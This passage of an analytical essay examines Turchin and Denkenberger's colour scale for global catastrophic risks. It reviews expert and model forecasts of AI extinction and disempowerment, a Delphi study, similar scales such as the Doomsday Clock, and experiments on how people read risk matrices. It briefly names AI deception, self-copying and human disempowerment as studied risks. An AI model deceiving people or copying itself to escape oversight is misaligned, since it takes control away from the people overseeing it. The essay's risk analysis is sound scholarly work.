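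Denkenberger seems to have noticed the problem by the time of his polls. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the question on definitions didn't count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people estimated the chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%. Two comments that are probably Denkenberger's own give figures of 15% and 60%. In the second, the writer explains that the definition matters a great deal to someone who thinks disempowerment is much more likely than catastrophe. If these are his estimates, his colour for AI depends on the definition. It would be red if disempowerment counts, but might not be if only extinction does, since the writer of the first comment thinks AGI is relatively unlikely to wipe people out.

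In the newest expert forecasts, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These forecasts need to be converted, and the paper's minimum factor of 0.01 gives 0.02% and 0.1%, which would make AI yellow or put it on the border between yellow and orange.

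That factor is almost certainly too low for AI, because a hostile AI, unlike an eruption or a crop failure, might seek out the survivors. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecast was 12% for an AI catastrophe of this size and about 3% for extinction, so they seem to have thought that roughly one such catastrophe in four would cause extinction. Dividing one median by another is crude, but applying a factor of a quarter to the 2026 forecasts gives 0.5% and 2.5%, which are both orange.

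Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and the models' median answer was 10%, on the border between orange and red. This result shouldn't decide between the two colours, because Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have already published. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

### A study that doesn't fit the scale

The most detailed recent survey of AI risks seems at first to support the red rating. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons development and self-copying, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes additional measures.

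But the study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than Turchin and Denkenberger did. It counted anything that caused more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, which is about a thousandth of the number in the paper's definition of a global catastrophe. The severity table published by MIT FutureTech also puts a total surveillance state in the top category, along with threats to the existence of humanity, and the researchers told experts to rate each risk by its worst kind of harm. There is no way to work out how much of the 21.5% is extinction. It may be very little, since the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

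The 21.5% estimate is also hard to convert to a century because it covers only five years. If it applied to every five-year period in a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 99%. However, there is no reason to expect a constant rate when the technology is changing this fast, and the result would still have to be adjusted for the difference between a million deaths and extinction. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

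MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* may still make a better case for strict regulation than the scale does. It notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and make countermeasures compulsory. This argument applies to a catastrophe that kills a million people, and it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction.

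### Urgency and the test for purple

Turchin and Denkenberger also say that AI would be a purple risk if people could be sure that strong AI would appear within 100 years and would probably be harmful. This condition is odd because purple otherwise means an immediate emergency, and a machine that was certain to arrive in 90 years would hardly be imminent. Judged by probability, a certain arrival and a probable disaster would only make AI red.

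In 2026 most experts did not think AI met the condition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That is close to certainty, and the 100 years would run until 2126. But the condition fails on its second half, because 57.5% of the same experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did almost 70% of superforecasters. Marcus Williams of OpenAI would disagree. According to Klainerman, Williams estimates a 70% chance of human extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

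The more useful test is the five-year rule, which can raise an urgent risk by one colour. In 2017 Turchin and Denkenberger placed AGI two or three decades away, too far off for the rule to apply. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date in spring 2026 was 2050, with a one in four chance that it comes by 2039. Such dates are uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of describing full automation in the 2023 survey gave medians more than 69 years apart. The dates may also be too late. The same panel expected the best AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

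For AI, though, the deadline comes before AGI itself, because the safeguards have to be ready before anyone builds the dangerous system. If AGI arrives in 2039 and it takes ten years to learn how to control it, the work has to start by 2029. By this reasoning, the rule applies now and raises the typical expert estimate from orange to red. This is a better case for the rating than Turchin and Denkenberger had in 2018, because it doesn't depend on an unstated weight for severity or on agreeing to skip the probability. However, anyone who already rated AI red would have to raise it to purple, which is awkward.

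## How the scale was received, and what experiments show about coloured risk charts

The special issue's editors, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, treated the scale as a tool for talking to policymakers. They wrote in their introduction that such a tool has to leave out details. They compared the scale with a classification by Shahar Avin and colleagues in the same issue, which serves research more than communication. That classification sorts dangers by which critical systems they would damage, how the damage could spread around the world and how prevention could fail. The editors thought the two approaches were likely to be "highly complementary".

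A supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war, for example, could both block sunlight and ruin harvests. A classification based on which system is damaged would group them together. On the colour scale, one is yellow and the other is orange, so an official could not learn from the colours that the same emergency food supply would help with both.

Other papers in the issue cast doubt on rating dangers one at a time. Liu, Lauta and Maas describe "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly from several intertwined causes. Kareiva and Carranza worry about ecosystem stresses that amplify one another in unexpected ways. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Kareiva's work when they discuss chains of catastrophes, but they still rate most hazards separately, so it is unclear which colour a slow decline with several causes would get.

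### Questions from readers

When Turchin and Denkenberger announced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk, one reader asked who the scale was for. The reader wrote that people who already followed global risks would find it simplistic, and that it might be too simple even for a curious layperson. The reader thought it could help draw policymakers' attention to neglected red and orange risks, but asked where that conversation would take place. In the United States, the reader added, the important discussions seemed to be happening at a more technical level, in bodies such as the Department of Homeland Security, where a focus on interventions would be more helpful.

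Turchin replied that no global platform existed yet, which concedes the reader's point for now. He expected the United Nations to eventually create something like a committee on global risk prevention, which would use the scale much as other organisations use theirs for hurricanes, volcanic eruptions or military readiness. A warning scale is useful when an organisation issues the ratings and others have agreed how to respond, as space agencies have with their thresholds for asteroids. Turchin and Denkenberger attached a level of action to each colour, but nobody had agreed to carry it out.

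The reader also suggested formalising the ranking of risks by available interventions as well as by probability. If Turchin and Denkenberger could show that the ranking doesn't depend much on probability, they might win over people who distrust the probability estimates. Turchin and Denkenberger left most of this to future work, including better estimates of cost-effectiveness and perhaps a separate scale for interventions.

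On the Effective Altruism Forum, the reader who questioned the yellow rating for global warming suggested separate labels for moderate and runaway warming. Turchin agreed that there were two kinds. He thought people underestimated the runaway kind, but said very little scientific literature supported this view. Another commenter proposed replacing climate change with the disasters it might cause, such as worldwide famine. The paper already does this in part, because it includes abrupt climate change among the possible causes of a food shortfall, which it rates orange.

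The same commenter suggested modelling how each danger grows over time and marking the points after which it would escalate irreversibly. This would suit climate change and AI better than one colour for a whole century.

Another reader noticed that the chart in Turchin and Denkenberger's post placed non-aligned AI under human extinction, and asked why an AI that used up every available resource would spare the rest of life on Earth. In the paper, AI was one column over, under the destruction of all life on Earth, but Turchin had misplaced it when he redrew the chart to make it easier to read. The mistake removed the most likely reason for rating AI higher than synthetic biology. Turchin corrected the chart.

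The reader also wondered whether AI belonged one column further up, since humans might be the only civilisation in the universe. One author replied that they wanted to rank false vacuum decay above AI, because a more powerful civilisation might contain a bad AI. Turchin added that AI would not destroy civilisations mature enough to have built their own AI. It is odd for AI's place on a chart for policymakers to depend on how well alien civilisations could resist it.

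### Uptake and similar scales

The scale doesn't seem to have become one of the field's main reference points. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped them by shared references. They described the main documents in each group, chosen for their citations, links to other work or frequent use of the two terms. They discuss several classification schemes, including one by Avin and colleagues, but not the colour scale.

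They knew of the scale's authors. Denkenberger is one of the two people with the most publications in their data, and they describe a taxonomy of AI risks that he and Turchin published in 2020. The taxonomy distinguishes narrow AI, which cannot improve itself, from young AI, which can, and mature AI, which has vastly superhuman abilities after a long period of self-improvement.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists Turchin and Denkenberger's paper on its website, and a 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to the announcement in a discussion of national risk assessments, but neither the listing nor the comment used the scale.

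Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, also borrowed from the Torino scale. He proposed a version for AI on the science blogging site Science 2.0, without mentioning Turchin and Denkenberger. He wanted to compare dangers as different as disruption of the stock market, loss of trust in the news and a superintelligence whose goals conflict with humanity's. He gave each danger one of five likelihood bands, from "very low" (0.01% or less) to "very high" (50% or more), and one of three levels of severity. He did this separately for the next 10 years, the next 30 years and the long term.

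In Dorigo's scheme, an existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01% and 9 if it is lower. Threats that could cause major disruption to society score from 4 to 8, so a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity outranks an almost certain social upheaval. With only two scores for existential threats, the scheme can barely rank them against each other. A 0.02% chance of ending humanity gets the same score as a 90% chance, whereas on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale the first would be yellow and the second red.

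Dorigo calls his likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and warns against using the scores to allocate resources. He thinks the scores are useful because people who disagree about a number have to discuss their reasons. Turchin and Denkenberger hoped for the same kind of debate among researchers, but they also tied each colour to a level of public effort, which is the kind of use Dorigo warns against.

The Doomsday Clock is much better known than either scale. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its Science and Security Board sets the clock every year in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties,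 climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons.

Turchin and Denkenberger described the Doomsday Clock as the only more general scale for several global risks. They thought it was oriented towards nuclear war and climate change and communicated "only emotional impact". The clock's coverage is now wider. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) discusses the growing use of large language models in critical processes and concerns about their accuracy. But the clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight still doesn't correspond to any probability, and a single clock can't show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

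The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock and can move it by a few seconds. Turchin and Denkenberger's red rating for all dangers combined, however, would stay the same if the chance of extinction rose from 10% to 50%.

### Bands and borders

A reader on each forum singled out the paper's second chart as the helpful one. It is a risk matrix, a grid that plots dangers with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Governments and companies use such grids widely, and critics have attacked them for years. Turchin and Denkenberger say that the Torino scale's way of trading size against probability "has some difficulties" and cite Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, but they don't explain the difficulties.

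A basic problem is that two risks of the same colour can differ much more in probability than two risks on either side of a border. For example, 0.2% and 9% are both orange, but 11% is red. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would cut one risk from 9% to 0.2%, and the second would cut another from 11% to 9%. The first would reduce the chance of extinction by more than four times as much, but only the second would change a risk's colour, from red to orange.

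Any scale with a few levels has boundaries between them, but those boundaries do the most harm when people use the colours to measure progress or divide a budget.

### How well people read risk matrices

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks either in a short text or in one of three matrices: a standard grid, one with square cells, or one with cells that grew larger towards the high-risk corner. The likelihood bands came from the UK's National Risk Register, in which each band stands for risks about five times as likely as those in the band below.

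People could mostly read the information. On simple questions, such as how likely a risk was, the four groups averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. They did much worse on 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two had become less likely by the larger amount. People with the standard matrix averaged 7.60 on these questions and people with text averaged 7.21, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only people with the growing-cell matrix did significantly better than those with text, averaging 7.75.

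The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels. Some people saw levels numbered from 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times greater than the one before, but the labels that showed the true multiples raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. The improvement held up when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading a multiple straight off the axis. They also compared a separate legend with explanations built into the display. These are the average scores out of 18:

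| Labels | Explanations | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate legend | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate legend | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

With the better labels and a separate legend, the text group had a higher average than either matrix group. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the numbers rather than the picture. The matrix groups did better than the text group when Sutherland and colleagues added the scores from the simple questions, but the effect was small.

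Turchin and Denkenberger's colours have the same weakness as the labels from 1 to 5. From green through yellow and orange to red, the lower border of each colour is a hundred times higher than the one before, but the colours look like even steps. Labelling them 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 would make the difference visible. Such labels might not help as much as they did in the experiment, where the steps were only fivefold and people compared one or two flood risks at a time. The lowest likelihood band in the experiment, below 0.2%, would contain every white, green and yellow risk on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale.

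Experts may need clearer labels too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary axes. They also cite research in which engineering students had particular difficulty with negative exponents, as in 10⁻⁴.

Turchin and Denkenberger misuse a similar notation in the lower rows of their chart. They write "10E-4" for one in 10,000, but in standard computer notation this means 10 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,000. Read literally, the row labelled "10E-4 - 0.001" starts and ends at the same number.

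A different design would show the uncertainty in each rating. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, healthcare professionals rated the same scenarios on an ordinary matrix and on a chart where they could mark a range for both likelihood and severity. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for likelihood. The study doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, but a range would suit AI risk, because a single red label doesn't show how widely researchers' estimates differ.

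### What colour adds

Sutherland and colleagues didn't test colour, though they thought someone should. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu from Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, describes randomised studies that did, using forced choices and questions about how much people would pay. People's decisions were biased towards moving a risk from one colour of cell to another. The evidence is still preliminary, and none of it comes from tests of Turchin and Denkenberger's scale.

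If the bias carries over, people choosing between the two programmes above would be drawn to the one that cuts a risk from 11% to 9%, because the risk's colour changes from red to orange. The effect was strongest in highly numerate people, so researchers might be especially prone to it, even though they are the audience best able to work with the underlying numbers.

Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend avoiding colour in risk matrices meant to inform rather than persuade. Turchin and Denkenberger want to do both. They want experts to compare dangers on common terms, which is a reason to leave the colours out, but they also want to correct what they see as policymakers' neglect of AI. For that purpose, a bias towards moving risks out of the red category might even be welcome.

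There is less evidence that red affects judgement simply by being red. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, covers a well-known group of studies in which people saw red briefly before a test. Some found that seeing red made people do worse, but 28 of the 50 results showed no effect and 7 were mixed. In one group of results on risk-taking and impulsive decisions, 17 were positive, 5 were negative and 13 were unclear. These experiments mostly tested exposure to a colour. On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, red also means at least a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that would probably alarm people whatever colour was used.
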